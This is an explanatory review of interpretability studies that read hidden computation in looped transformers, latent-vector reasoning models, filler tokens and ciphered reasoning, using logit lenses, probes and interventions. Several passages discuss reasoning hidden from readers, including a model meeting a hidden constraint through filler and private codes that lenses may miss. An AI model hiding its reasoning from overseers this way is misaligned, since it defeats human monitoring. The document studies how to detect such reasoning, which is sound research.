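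On ordinary text, the prediction after loop 3 already matched the final one for 92 per cent of tokens. The model's stopping gate gave an average probability of 34 per cent to stopping after loop 3 and 49 per cent to stopping after loop 4, so it supports this finding less strongly than Wang and Reid suggest.

Huginn's curves are flatter. For a prompt asking for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable by loop 2 or 3 and stayed readable until the end of the 16 loops. No single lens showed this whole span, because each one worked only for the one or two loops before its target. A lens aimed at the end of loop 4 ranked "Tokyo" first in loops 2 and 3, and a lens aimed at the end of loop 8 ranked it first in loop 7.

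This limited range can produce a misleading trend. When Wang and Reid put a target at the end of every loop, the number of concepts they could read in Huginn stayed roughly level across most of the loops, at between 31 and 44 per loop, and rose sharply only in the final layers, to 92. With targets at only four of the loop ends, the number seemed to grow steadily because the later layers were on average closer to a target.

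A flat curve also doesn't mean that the model stored the concept once and did nothing more to it. Huginn normally receives its input again in every loop, but Wang and Reid removed the input from loop 8 onward. The answer's typical rank, which had been 11 until then, fell to 2,749 within one loop and then to about 40,000, no better than chance.

Taking the input away might simply have broken the model, so the researchers also replaced it halfway through with the input from a different prompt. In all 30 configurations, the model gave the answer to the new prompt, even when the switch came as late as loop 12. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one came close to the top of the list within about four. This is good evidence that Huginn works its answer out again from the input in every loop. (Whether the hidden state as a whole stops changing is a separate question.)

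### Changing a concept in only one loop

Wang and Reid tested all three models with eleven families of experiments repeated from Anthropic's study. In one, they swapped a concept, such as a country, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. The swap worked in 42 per cent of 192 trials in Qwen, close to Anthropic's result. In the looped models, the result depended on where they made the swap. For Huginn, a "window" in the table below is the stretch of loops that one lens can read.

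| Where they swapped the concept | All trials | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4 | 38% | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 21% | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 25% | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Huginn, last three windows | 13% | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Huginn, last window only | 13% | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 3% | 1 | 0 | 2 |

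The fourth category, number words, never worked in either looped model.

The failures in Ouro had two causes. When a swap made only in loop 2 failed, the new answer had typically reached rank 7 by the end of that loop, but by the end of loop 4 it had dropped to rank 44 and the original answer was back in first place. The swap changes only two directions in the hidden state, so the rest still encodes the prompt, and later loops can recompute the original concept from it. When the researchers made the swap only in loop 4, no later loop could undo it, but the original answer already ranked first and the new one rose only to rank 11.

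Wang and Reid conclude from this that a change to Ouro has to cover every remaining loop. The table supports this conclusion for months and animals. But for countries, a change in loop 2 alone worked in 31 of 48 trials, nearly as often as a change in all three loops. They point out that the J-lens directions for different countries are further apart than those for different months, which may make the change harder to undo.

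Deleting concepts gave similar results, with an important exception. When the researchers removed the direction for the prompt's key concept from loop 2 alone, Ouro kept all 42 of its correct answers. When they removed it from loops 2 to 4, Ouro kept 71 per cent. But when they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from loop 2 alone, it kept only 6. The later loops can apparently restore one missing concept from the others, but not a whole group. Testing only one direction in loop 2 would therefore wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use that loop's concepts.

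In Huginn, changes in the last window alone had the same effect as changes in all three windows. This fits with a model that keeps rebuilding its state from the input, so that earlier changes fade before it answers.

Two further experiments tested whether the models could name a concept inserted by the researchers. In the first, the researchers replaced the word a model had already selected and was about to output with another. The new word reached the top five in 98 per cent of trials in Huginn, 80 per cent in Ouro and 69 per cent in Qwen. In the second, the researchers added a concept that was not already part of the model's computation and asked the model what it was thinking about. The added concept was Ouro's most likely word in 31 per cent of cases. In Huginn, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100, and Qwen also failed.

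Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training, which scored the model's prediction after every loop. But such training can't be necessary for naming planted concepts in general, because ordinary models without it named some in experiments by Lindsey, by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, and by Lederman and Mahowald. Those experiments also differed in how they planted concepts and worded their questions, so the failures here may partly reflect the method.

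*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* concludes that the workspace survives looping, but that the loops change where a researcher can read or alter it. The evidence is stronger for Ouro than for Huginn. When the researchers swapped an unspoken step in two-step questions, the answer changed to match in 52 per cent of trials in Qwen, 29 per cent in Ouro and only 6 per cent in Huginn. But Huginn could answer only 28 per cent of those questions without the swap, so its low score may reflect its ability more than its workspace. The three models also differ in size, training data and design, so no difference between them can be attributed to looping alone. The main results held in a version of Ouro with further training in reasoning.

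### Readable because training made it readable

The logit lens decodes Ouro's states well at the end of each loop but poorly in between. At the loop ends, it gave the token the model wrote next an average probability of 61 to 65 per cent. In the middle of a loop, its top token was the right one at only 1 to 7 per cent of positions. The next token's probability curve therefore has four sharp peaks, one at the end of each loop. The peaks arise because Ouro was trained to predict well after every loop, so the drop after each one doesn't mean that the model has become less sure of its answer.

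These peaks make the loop ends useful for tracking how a prediction changes, and the logit lens is enough for this. Silent content is probably harder to find there, because training pushes the state at the loop end towards the next token, and a concept the model isn't about to write need not appear in that prediction. In the boot riddle, Wang and Reid found "Italy" by reading the middle layers with a lens fitted for that loop.

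Huginn had no such training, and its states are weakly readable at every depth. With the logit lens, the top token matched the model's own next token at 15 to 25 per cent of positions throughout the loops, against 63 per cent at the very end. Wang and Reid suggest that the states are readable at every depth because the number of loops varied during training, which forced the model to make usable predictions from many depths. This explains only part of the result, because training never applies the unembedding directly to these states.

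The two groups that studied Huginn also disagree about the fourth layer. Lu and colleagues found that the logit lens gave nonsense there. Wang and Reid found that the next token's logit-lens probability peaked after that layer in each loop. Neither group explains the difference. Lu and colleagues read the last token of short sums, while Wang and Reid averaged over all positions in eight conversations, so the layer may behave differently on different text. Until someone tests this, it would be unwise to assume that either pattern holds for all text.

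### When a concept rises and then falls

Wang and Reid also asked the models which currency "the boot-shaped country" used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. The researchers used sparse decomposition to count the layers and positions where each word was active. In Ouro, "Euro" peaked at 259 in loop 2 and fell to 188 by loop 4, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390. Huginn incorrectly answered the euro, and "Italy" and related words were almost absent from its readings.

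A word's probability can fall simply because another word's score has risen, but this count doesn't use probabilities, and the pattern held in all twelve versions of the count that the researchers tried. However, the pattern comes from one prompt, and nobody removed "euro" in loop 2 to test whether it influenced the answer, so we can't yet say that Ouro considered the euro and rejected it.

Small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks make it easier to interpret a rise and fall, because researchers know every intermediate value. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained looped models with only three layers to follow chains of relations. The input gives a starting entity $e_0$ and a list of relations $r_1, r_2, \dots$, and each step applies the next relation:

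$$e_k=r_k(e_{k-1})$$

Training scored only the final answer and used chains of up to 11 steps. The unembedding can show the intermediate entities because each is a token in the vocabulary.

One design, MR-Loop, receives its input again in every loop. At the position where the model gives its answer, the logit lens showed the next entity in the chain after each loop, with 100 per cent accuracy even on chains of 14 steps. Each entity's probability therefore rises to the top, then falls as the model moves to the next step. When the researchers replaced the state at this position with one from another chain, the model applied the next relation from the original chain to the other chain's entity, so it was using the entity that the lens showed.

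The other design, DR-Loop, receives its input only once and spreads the computation across positions in the text. The entity $e_k$ becomes readable at the position of relation $r_k$, and with each loop this happens one or two positions further along. At any one position, the right entity's probability rises and may then fall in later loops, so someone who reads only the last loop could miss it.

### Average first, or find the peak first?

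If a concept peaks at different loops for different inputs, the order of the calculation matters. Suppose that one input gives a concept a probability of 0.9 in loop 4 and 0.1 in every other loop, and a second input does the same in loop 6. If we first average over the inputs, the highest value in any loop is 0.5. If we first take each input's own peak and then average, we get 0.9. In general, for $B$ inputs,

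$$\max_t\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b^{(t)}\;\le\;\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\max_t p_b^{(t)}$$

where $p_b^{(t)}$ is the concept's probability for input $b$ after loop $t$. The left side shows how strongly the inputs agree on one loop. The right side shows how strongly the concept appears at some point, whenever that is.

Liang and colleagues use both methods, which measure different quantities, and warn readers not to confuse them. By the first method, DR-Loop's entities peaked at 0.95 to 1.00 within the trained range and at 0.90 to 0.92 for steps 12 and 13. By the second, the average peak on 29-step chains fell from 0.982 at step 5 to 0.713 at step 16.

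For each input, the second method picks the loop where the concept's probability is highest, so random fluctuations push the result up, and more so when there are more loops. Applying the same calculation to an unrelated word would show how much of the peak comes from these fluctuations.

Averaging might also explain the odd result in Lu and colleagues' sums. If the intermediate digit ranked above the final one for only a loop or two, and at a different point in each sum, its average curve would show a low, broad bump instead of a clear lead. The final digit could then rank higher on average in every loop, even though the intermediate digit briefly led in most sums.

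### Still readable, no longer usable

The lens can keep showing the right entity after the model can no longer use it. Liang and colleagues tested this in DR-Loop by copying the hidden state for the entity $e_2$ to a later position in the chain for one loop. If the model could still use $e_2$, it should apply the relation at the next position to it.

When the researchers copied the state from the loop where $e_2$ first became readable, the correct result reached a probability of 0.650. When they copied the state from five loops later, it reached only 0.038, although the lens still ranked $e_2$ first in 96.9 per cent of cases. They then added the average difference between the early and late states to the late state, which raised the probability to 0.698. Subtracting that difference from the early state lowered the probability to 0.031.

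This makes a high, steady curve hard to interpret, because a concept may stay at the top of the list for many loops while the model uses it in only the first few. Liang and colleagues warn that a logit-lens reading alone is not evidence that the model uses a concept. Their work is one of the clearest demonstrations of this problem, because the two states hold the same entity and differ mainly in when the model computed it.

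Conversely, some models gave correct answers even though the lens barely showed the intermediate values. In another task, each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the divisor is 50 and the next input is 10, a current number of 3 or 8 gives 31, so a model can get the right result without distinguishing the two. With this divisor, MR-Loop succeeded on longer chains than it had trained on, but the lens showed its early intermediate values only weakly, and the sequence became clear only near the end.

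Liang and colleagues suggest that the model merges values whenever the difference between them no longer matters. If so, a missing intermediate value could mean that the model uses a shortcut. But their models are tiny and their tasks have exact rules that ordinary text lacks, so it isn't clear how often this happens in a model such as Ouro.

### Better spoken answers, worse probes

More loops might also help a model put what it represents into words. To test this on Ouro, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, compared the model's spoken judgements with linear probes, which they trained to make the same judgements from the hidden states at 80 per cent depth. One task was to judge whether an answer was safe, and the other was to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. They trained each probe on 16,000 examples and measured the gap:

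$$\mathrm{gap}=\mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{probe}}-\mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{spoken}}$$

The gap between probe accuracy and spoken accuracy generally narrowed as the number of loops rose from one to eight. This was partly because the spoken judgements improved overall and partly because the probes slowly got worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, if spoken accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent while probe accuracy falls from 85 to 80, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 10, and the probe's decline accounts for a third of that reduction.

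Chen and colleagues suggest that looping may degrade the information in the hidden states. The information may instead have changed into a form that a linear probe can't read, since such a probe can only use what a weighted sum can pick out, or it may have moved to a layer the researchers didn't read. Ouro's training also used only four loops, so a decline in loops 5 to 8 could come from running the model for more loops than it was trained on. Whatever the cause, a looped model could become better at a task while a probe of its hidden states becomes less reliable.

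In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used Lindsey's method to make vectors for 50 concepts. They injected these vectors into Ouro and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. They took each vector from one of up to eight loops and added it in one of up to eight loops, with 64 trials per concept. A larger language model judged the replies.

The model was more likely to detect a concept added closer to the last loop, but it became better at naming the concept only when it was added in the last loop. This agrees with Wang and Reid's finding that Ouro's later loops often undo an earlier change. It also counts against the idea that a looped model might monitor its own hidden states, since running more loops after the concept was added didn't make it easier to recognise.

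Even the success in the last loop may not involve recognition. A vector added there passes through only a few layers before the unembedding, so it may just make the concept's word more likely to appear in the reply. Lederman and Mahowald proposed a similar explanation for ordinary models. Chen and colleagues ran trials without a planted concept and subtracted the false alarms from the detection scores, but that doesn't show whether the model named a planted concept because it recognised the concept or because the vector made the word more likely.

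## What do the probes show when hidden vectors, filler tokens or ciphers replace readable reasoning?

A looped model does its extra computation at one position. Other models spread it over many positions, as in ordinary written reasoning, but people can't read the steps. These models may write dots or enciphered words, or pass vectors from one position to the next without writing anything. Researchers have applied lenses to all three kinds, mostly on tasks where they already know the intermediate steps.

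### Feeding the hidden state back in

An ordinary model turns its final hidden state $h_t$ into a token and looks up that token's vector to get its next input. Hao and colleagues skipped this detour in Coconut (2024), the model that started this line of research. CODI, a later design, also skips it but first sends the hidden state through a small trained network $g$:

$$x_{t+1}=\begin{cases}E(\text{token}_t)&\text{ordinary model}\\ h_t&\text{Coconut}\\ g(h_t)&\text{CODI}\end{cases}$$

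Here $E$ is the table of token vectors. A marker token switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of latent vectors (six in most of the experiments below), a second marker switches it back to text to write the answer. In this mode, a result from the last layer can reach the first layer at the next position without passing through a word. Each latent vector has its own position, unlike the passes of a loop, so later positions can attend to it.

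Coconut and CODI both learn from written reasoning, as *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) explains. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its steps, and training replaces those steps with latent vectors in stages. CODI trains one network as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out the steps, the student uses latent vectors, and training pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

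### Which steps appear, and which are missing

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained three-layer CODI models on polynomial iteration, the multiply-and-add task that also appeared in the work on looped models. From the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_{n+1}$, the model has to compute

$$s_1=x_1,\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}\,x_t+1 \pmod{50}$$

and give the last value. For the inputs 3, 10 and 7, the intermediate value $s_2$ is 31, and the answer is 31 × 7 + 1 = 218, which leaves 18. This is a two-hop problem. Every number from 0 to 49 is a single token, so the lens can show every step.

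Liang and Pan measured the probability that the logit lens gave to the true intermediate value at each latent position, averaged over all layers and test problems. For two-hop problems, the average probability of $s_2$ ranged from 36 to 71 per cent across the six latent positions, compared with 2 per cent for a blind guess. The average includes early layers, so it probably understates how clearly $s_2$ can be read in the best layer. A linear probe trained to recognise $s_2$ was almost always right.

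The model also used these vectors. When the researchers blocked the answer position from attending to the latent vectors and the markers around them, the model got 3.8 per cent of its previously correct answers right. Unblocking only the second vector raised that to 97 per cent, while unblocking only the sixth raised it to 28 per cent.

They then replaced the state at one position with the state from a problem that had the same last input but a different $s_2$. Swapping at the first latent position produced the other problem's answer in 80 per cent of cases. Swapping at the fifth did so in 0.5 per cent, although the lens still showed $s_2$ there. Similarly, the looped model's later states stayed readable after they had stopped being usable. But the method may explain part of the drop, because an early swap changes every later vector, while a late one leaves the earlier copies of $s_2$ in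 place.

The last input, $x_3$, never became readable in the latent vectors. Attention carried it straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with $s_2$, so even in the clearest case the final step happened outside the latent reasoning.

In three-hop problems, the first intermediate value appeared early and the second was clearest at the closing marker. Most training runs showed this order, but some showed only the second value. With four or more hops, the lens usually showed only the last intermediate value, and sometimes the last two in order. In a five-hop problem, for example, $s_4$ appeared in the early latent positions and $s_5$ towards the end, but $s_2$ and $s_3$ did not appear, even at the input positions. Lack of space doesn't explain the missing values. Six vectors could hold all four values, and in 31-hop problems, raising the number of vectors to 20 didn't reliably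 bring back earlier steps.

### A shortcut that the arithmetic allows

Liang and Pan trace the missing steps to the arithmetic. If $d$ is the largest number that divides both the input $x_t$ and the modulus $m$ (here 50), then $d$ different values of $s_{t-1}$ give the same $s_t$. With an input of 10, the 50 possible values shrink to 5. Of the inputs from 1 to 49, only 20 lose nothing in this way, so the chance that the last three steps all preserve everything is

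$$\left(\tfrac{20}{49}\right)^3\approx 7\%$$

The answer therefore usually depends on the last few inputs and a rough summary of everything before them. A model that follows only the late values can often answer correctly without computing the whole chain.

If the modulus is prime, no input loses anything and the shortcut disappears. Liang and Pan's accuracy figures, averaged over chains of up to 32 inputs, show what happens then:

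| Modulus | Model that writes its steps | CODI | Model that answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 46 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 48 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

With a modulus of 41, even the last intermediate value no longer appeared in the lens. The poor result for 46 also fits the explanation. Although 46 isn't prime, it is 2 × 23, so nearly every input that loses information only halves the number of possible values.

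The same patterns appeared when Liang and Pan replaced the arithmetic with random lookup tables. In five-hop problems, the model showed every step when all the tables mapped different inputs to the same output, only late steps when some tables did, and no steps when none did. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of prime numbers.

On these tasks, the researchers could use the lens readings to distinguish step-by-step work from a shortcut, mainly because they knew every intermediate value and how much information each step could lose. The same late values from an unfamiliar task would be much harder to interpret. The readings also depend on the training. When Liang and Pan removed both the teacher's written steps and the alignment with the teacher, the late values disappeared from the lens, but they remained readable when only the alignment was removed.

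### Word problems and conflicting results

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B on more varied problems. They first inserted the closing marker early to check whether the models needed their latent vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers with no latent vectors.

This contradicts an influential reading of Coconut. Hao and colleagues had decoded the vectors on one of these sets, found probability spread over several candidates, and suggested that the model explores several paths at once. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the top candidate in the first vector is already the model's final answer. Other researchers found parallel search in small models that learned latent reasoning from scratch, so each result may hold for the models studied.

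The models did need the vectors for arithmetic word problems. One problem asks how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens in Coconut's latent vectors included 30, then 40, then 70, with others in between, such as an end-of-text marker. To check for this pattern on a larger scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten most likely tokens for each vector for a complete known solution in which every number appeared before the result that depends on it.

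The search found a known solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. Solutions taken from other problems turned up in only 2 to 8 per cent, even when each problem had five chances to match. However, the search also accepted numbers from the question. When it didn't, the rate fell to between 8 and 17 per cent for three of the four models, whose vectors mostly held the results of calculations and not the numbers used in them. A known solution also appeared in 24 to 36 per cent of wrongly answered problems, so finding one doesn't show that the model followed it.

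Someone inspecting a model usually has no known solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the top number in a vector, list the calculations that could have produced it, and change one number in the question. For example, if a crossword takes 12 minutes instead of 10, a decoded 30 should become 36. They made three such changes for each step. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could assemble a full chain of steps for 93 per cent of correct answers when only one change per step had to give the predicted result, and for 67 per cent when all three did. For the Llama version, the rate was up to 49 percentage points lower. The test shows that the decoded number changes with the question, but not that the model uses it to reach the answer.

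These results look more favourable to step-by-step reasoning than those of Liang and Pan, but the tasks differ. The word problems have at most eight steps, and some steps don't depend on each other, as with the 30 and the 40. In polynomial iteration, every step depends on the one before.

Other researchers disagree even when they study the same design on similar problems. Goyal and colleagues found that a GPT-2 version of CODI alternates between storing numbers and calculating with them, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw no such alternation in Coconut and no clear alternation in the Llama version of CODI. In work separate from their Taboo study, Cywiński and colleagues found that the third and fifth vectors of a Llama version of CODI hold the first two results of a three-step problem. They showed by intervention that the model needs them.

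It isn't clear how much the hidden vectors help. Cywiński and colleagues measured a gain of 4.9 percentage points over answering directly, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured a loss of 2.4. Both compared different modes of one model. CODI's developers reported a gain of 24.7 points, but they compared separately trained models, so much of the gain probably came from the training.

### Numbers underneath the dots

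Filler tokens are symbols such as dots that a model writes, or receives in its prompt, between the question and the answer. They mean nothing, but each gives the model another position to compute at. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic replaced a model's written reasoning with dots and saw no benefit. A year later, Pfau and colleagues showed that, with special training, small models could learn to use dots.

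*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) applied the logit lens to such a model, with four layers and 34 million parameters. The model received seven groups of three digits and had to decide whether any three groups add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the first two layers, the lens mostly showed numbers from the calculation. Filler tokens began to appear in the third layer, and in the fourth they ranked first, often with a number from the hidden steps in second place.

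Bharadwaj then recovered the steps by taking the highest-ranked token that wasn't filler at each position. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Half of the training examples had written steps, so the second-ranked token may be what the model would write in its other format. The procedure also feeds each recovered token back in, so after the first one the model can write out its reasoning as usual.

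Much larger models now benefit from filler without special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, though these depended on the model and the filler. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint without losing accuracy on its main task, but outsiders can't run a logit lens on that model.

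In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) applied the logit lens to two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy on systems of equations from 31 to 61 per cent. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6), accuracy rose only from 21 to 24 per cent. For these sums, the lens showed the first number in the early dots and the second in later ones. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable but the total was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

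On the equations, the intermediate values were spread across the dots rather than held one step per dot. They appeared in order of layer, as they do when the model answers without filler. When the model wrote its reasoning out, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

To test whether the model uses the information stored at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored attention data for the filler positions from one question to another. When the questions added a given number to one fact, this raised the first question's answer from a typical rank of 96 to 11, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. On sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable had 93 per cent of the effect of copying all the filler positions, while copying the other 41 did little. The model therefore stores the number mostly at the positions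 where the lens shows it.

### Decoding without knowing the steps

Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that doesn't need the true values. For each question $i$, they take each token's probability at every filler position $t$ and every layer $\ell$ in the second half of the model, subtract its average over all $N$ questions, and add up the differences:

$$\mathrm{score}_i(w)=\sum_{\ell,t}\left(p^{(i)}_{\ell,t}(w)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}p^{(j)}_{\ell,t}(w)\right)$$

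The subtraction removes tokens that rank high whatever the question. Another language model, the judge, then sees the 50 best tokens, without the question or the answer, and guesses what the first model was working on. On questions the models answered correctly, the procedure found the intermediate values this often:

| Task | Model | Among the top two tokens | Among the judge's top two guesses |
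|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two facts (both needed) | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two facts (both needed) | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| A letter in an unnamed city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| A letter in an unnamed city or element | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

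The judge here, Claude Sonnet 4.6, added almost nothing on the equations, because random numbers and made-up variable names offer no clues. It added a lot on sums of two facts, and Brauer and colleagues tested why. The judge's accuracy fell to 36.4 per cent when they removed everything except numbers from DeepSeek's list, and to 39.2 per cent when they kept the words but replaced the two true numbers with random ones.

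They conclude that the judge chooses among numbers in the list rather than coming up with its own. The second result doesn't quite support this, because even after the numbers were no longer in the list, the judge named both in more than a third of cases. Presumably it saw words such as "tungsten" and knew the atomic number. That is a reasonable way to decode a hidden calculation, but it would fail wherever the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. The figures without the judge better measure what the lens itself recovers.

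A J-lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 showed all three values of a sum at the same layers and positions as the logit lens did, and the two lenses' accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points.

### English underneath a cipher

ROT-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". Anyone who recognises it can decode it easily, but researchers can use it to test whether a lens can read reasoning without being told the code. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model on its own reasoning converted to ROT-13, leaving its final answers in English. They then asked it 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. It answered 72 per cent correctly.

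In the middle-to-late layers, the logit lens often showed the English word that the model was about to write in cipher. The lens was most accurate around layer 58. Fang and Marks compare this to Llama-2, where the lens showed "flower" before the model wrote "花".

To rebuild whole passages, Fang and Marks took the lens's top token at every position of layer 58, dropped repeats and kept only tokens with a high enough score. For a question about the US president in 1905, the result began "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". A small language model then turned this into normal prose, and a larger one graded how closely the prose matched the true reasoning, from 0 to 10. Transcripts from layer 58 got much higher grades than those from layer 40, and dropping the low-scoring tokens raised the grades further. Fang and Marks call the accuracy substantial but show the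 grades only in a chart.

The procedure depends more on the true text than the word "unsupervised" suggests, because the researchers found that layer 58 was best by comparing the lens output with the correct translation. The small model may also have filled gaps from general knowledge, since many language models can state where Theodore Roosevelt was born. A transcript about unfamiliar facts would be a harder test.

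Fang and Marks also made concept vectors for the people and states in the questions, using a method similar to Lindsey's. These vectors lined up best with the hidden states around layer 20, when the model was writing the matching name in cipher. The model seems to represent the concept well before the logit lens shows the word, so the lens may be showing a late stage of translation from English into cipher.

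### Results that no token names

In all these experiments, the hidden result is something the vocabulary can express, usually a single number or name, and the researchers chose their tasks for this reason. Liang and Pan's numbers are all tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to drop more than half of their word problems before searching for unknown solutions, because the method works only with single-token numbers that don't repeat. ROT-13 replaces each word with exactly one other, so there is always an English word to find.

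Most of these models had also learned from readable steps. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions. The cipher model learned from translated English, and this training changed it too little to reorganise its middle layers much. Fang and Marks warn that a model that develops a private code through reinforcement learning that rewards only results might use a more complex code and have hidden states less tied to English.

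No single token expresses a goal, a probability distribution or an intention to deceive. Brauer and colleagues suggest that a good judge might still infer a goal or an intention from related words, but they haven't tested this, and none of their models was trying to hide anything. They consider distributions among the harder cases and leave open whether their method could detect them. Their readings would not show computation in the attention patterns or in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output.

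In polynomial iteration, even a simple result can lack a token. If the next input is 10, only the current value's remainder when divided by 5 matters, and ten of the 50 values share each remainder. If a model stored only the remainder, the lens would spread its probability over ten numbers and give the true one about 10 per cent. Some of the values missing from the longer chains may be stored in this form. Liang and Pan's linear probes would have missed them too, because they also looked for exact values. A probe trained to identify remainders could detect them.

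## Does a stable output mean that the internal state has settled?

A looped model can keep giving the same answer while its hidden state is still moving, because the output reflects the state only in part. So even if we take a lens reading once the output has stopped changing, the lens may show different words one loop later. This matters more for Ouro, whose states don't settle, than for Huginn, whose states mostly do.

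### Four things that can stop changing

"Convergence" in a looped model can refer to the top token, the output distribution, the score of one concept or the hidden state. The top token is the easiest to check. A stricter test compares the whole distribution $p^{(r)}$ after loop $r$ with the one before it, and counts the output as stable when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(r)}\,\|\,p^{(r-1)}\big)<\tau$$

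Geiping and colleagues use this rule to decide when to stop Huginn, separately for each token it generates. Their threshold $\tau$ is 0.0005, according to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), which compares stopping rules.

A concept's score has settled when it no longer changes at a given layer under a given lens. For the hidden state, a common measure is how far it moved in one loop, relative to its length:

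$$\delta_r=\frac{\|h^{(r)}-h^{(r-1)}\|}{\|h^{(r-1)}\|}$$

The state is at a fixed point if another loop leaves it unchanged. The distribution, the top token and every lens score then stay the same too, because they are calculated from the same numbers. If the layers after the loop use attention, as Huginn's do, the states of the earlier tokens must also have settled. But any of these readings can stay the same while the state is still changing.

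In a made-up example, the hidden state has three numbers, and the model uses them directly as the logits of three tokens, without normalising. The third number is the concept's logit, and it rises by 2 in each loop:

| Loop | State | Top token's probability | Concept's probability | KL divergence from previous loop | Relative change of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 0, 0) | 99.5% | 0.25% | – | – |
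| 2 | (6, 0, 2) | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.020 | 33% |
| 3 | (6, 0, 4) | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.13 | 32% |

The top token is the same in every loop, so a program that always picks the top token would write identical text, even though the concept's probability grows almost fiftyfold. The stricter test would detect this change, because the two KL divergences are about 40 and 260 times Huginn's threshold.

But the stricter test can miss changes too. Suppose the state has a fourth number that doesn't affect any logit. If the third number stays at 0 while the fourth goes from 0 to 10 and then to −10, the output never changes, even though the state moves by more than its own length each time.

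In a real model, moving the state in almost any direction changes the output at least slightly. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the state has numbers, so if every probability stayed exactly the same, the normalised state would normally be the same too. But a stopping rule only requires the change in the output to be small, and the state can move a long way in directions that the unembedding gives little weight before the KL divergence reaches the threshold.

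A state can also double in length without changing the output, because the final normalisation removes differences of scale. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, describe a case from earlier work by Sharma and Vu in which the states of small looped models grew to lengths in the thousands. Training had scored the output after every loop, but the score depended only on the normalised state, so it did not limit the length.

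The top token can also change when almost nothing else does. If two tokens have logits of 5.01 and 5.00 and the next loop swaps these values, the top token changes, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00005, a tenth of Huginn's threshold.

### Huginn settles while Ouro drifts

To find out whether the states of real looped models settle, Blayney and colleagues ran four of them for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems. They used the state after the last loop as an estimate of the fixed point and measured each layer's distance from it:

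$$d_{\ell,r}=\|h_{\ell,r}-h_{\ell,128}\|$$

The models were Huginn, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, a newer looped model called Parcae, and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model after its original training. In Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, the distance fell within a few loops and stayed low. The distance has to reach zero at loop 128, so only an early fall is evidence of settling. Ouro's state kept drifting and never reached a fixed point.

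The distance between Ouro's state in one loop and the next did fall to a low level, but shrinking steps alone don't show that a state is settling, because they can still add up to a large distance. If a state moves by $1/r$ in loop $r$, always in the same direction, its last step before loop 128 is shorter than 0.01, but it travels about 3.35 between loops 4 and 128, more than three times the length of its first step. It would also never settle, because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit.

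Even in a model that settles, each layer has its own fixed point. Suppose the state is a single number and the block has two layers. The first halves the number and adds 4, and the second subtracts 3. Starting from 10, the state at the end of each loop is 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching 2. The state after the first layer is 9, 7, 6, 5.5 and so on, approaching 5. Once the model has settled, the state still alternates between 5 and 2 within every loop.

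Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds for any block. If the state at the end of the loop no longer changes, the state after each layer inside it no longer changes either, but these states can differ from one another. This fits the repeating swings Lu and colleagues saw in Huginn's lens readings, because the readings can vary within each loop even when the state at every layer has settled.

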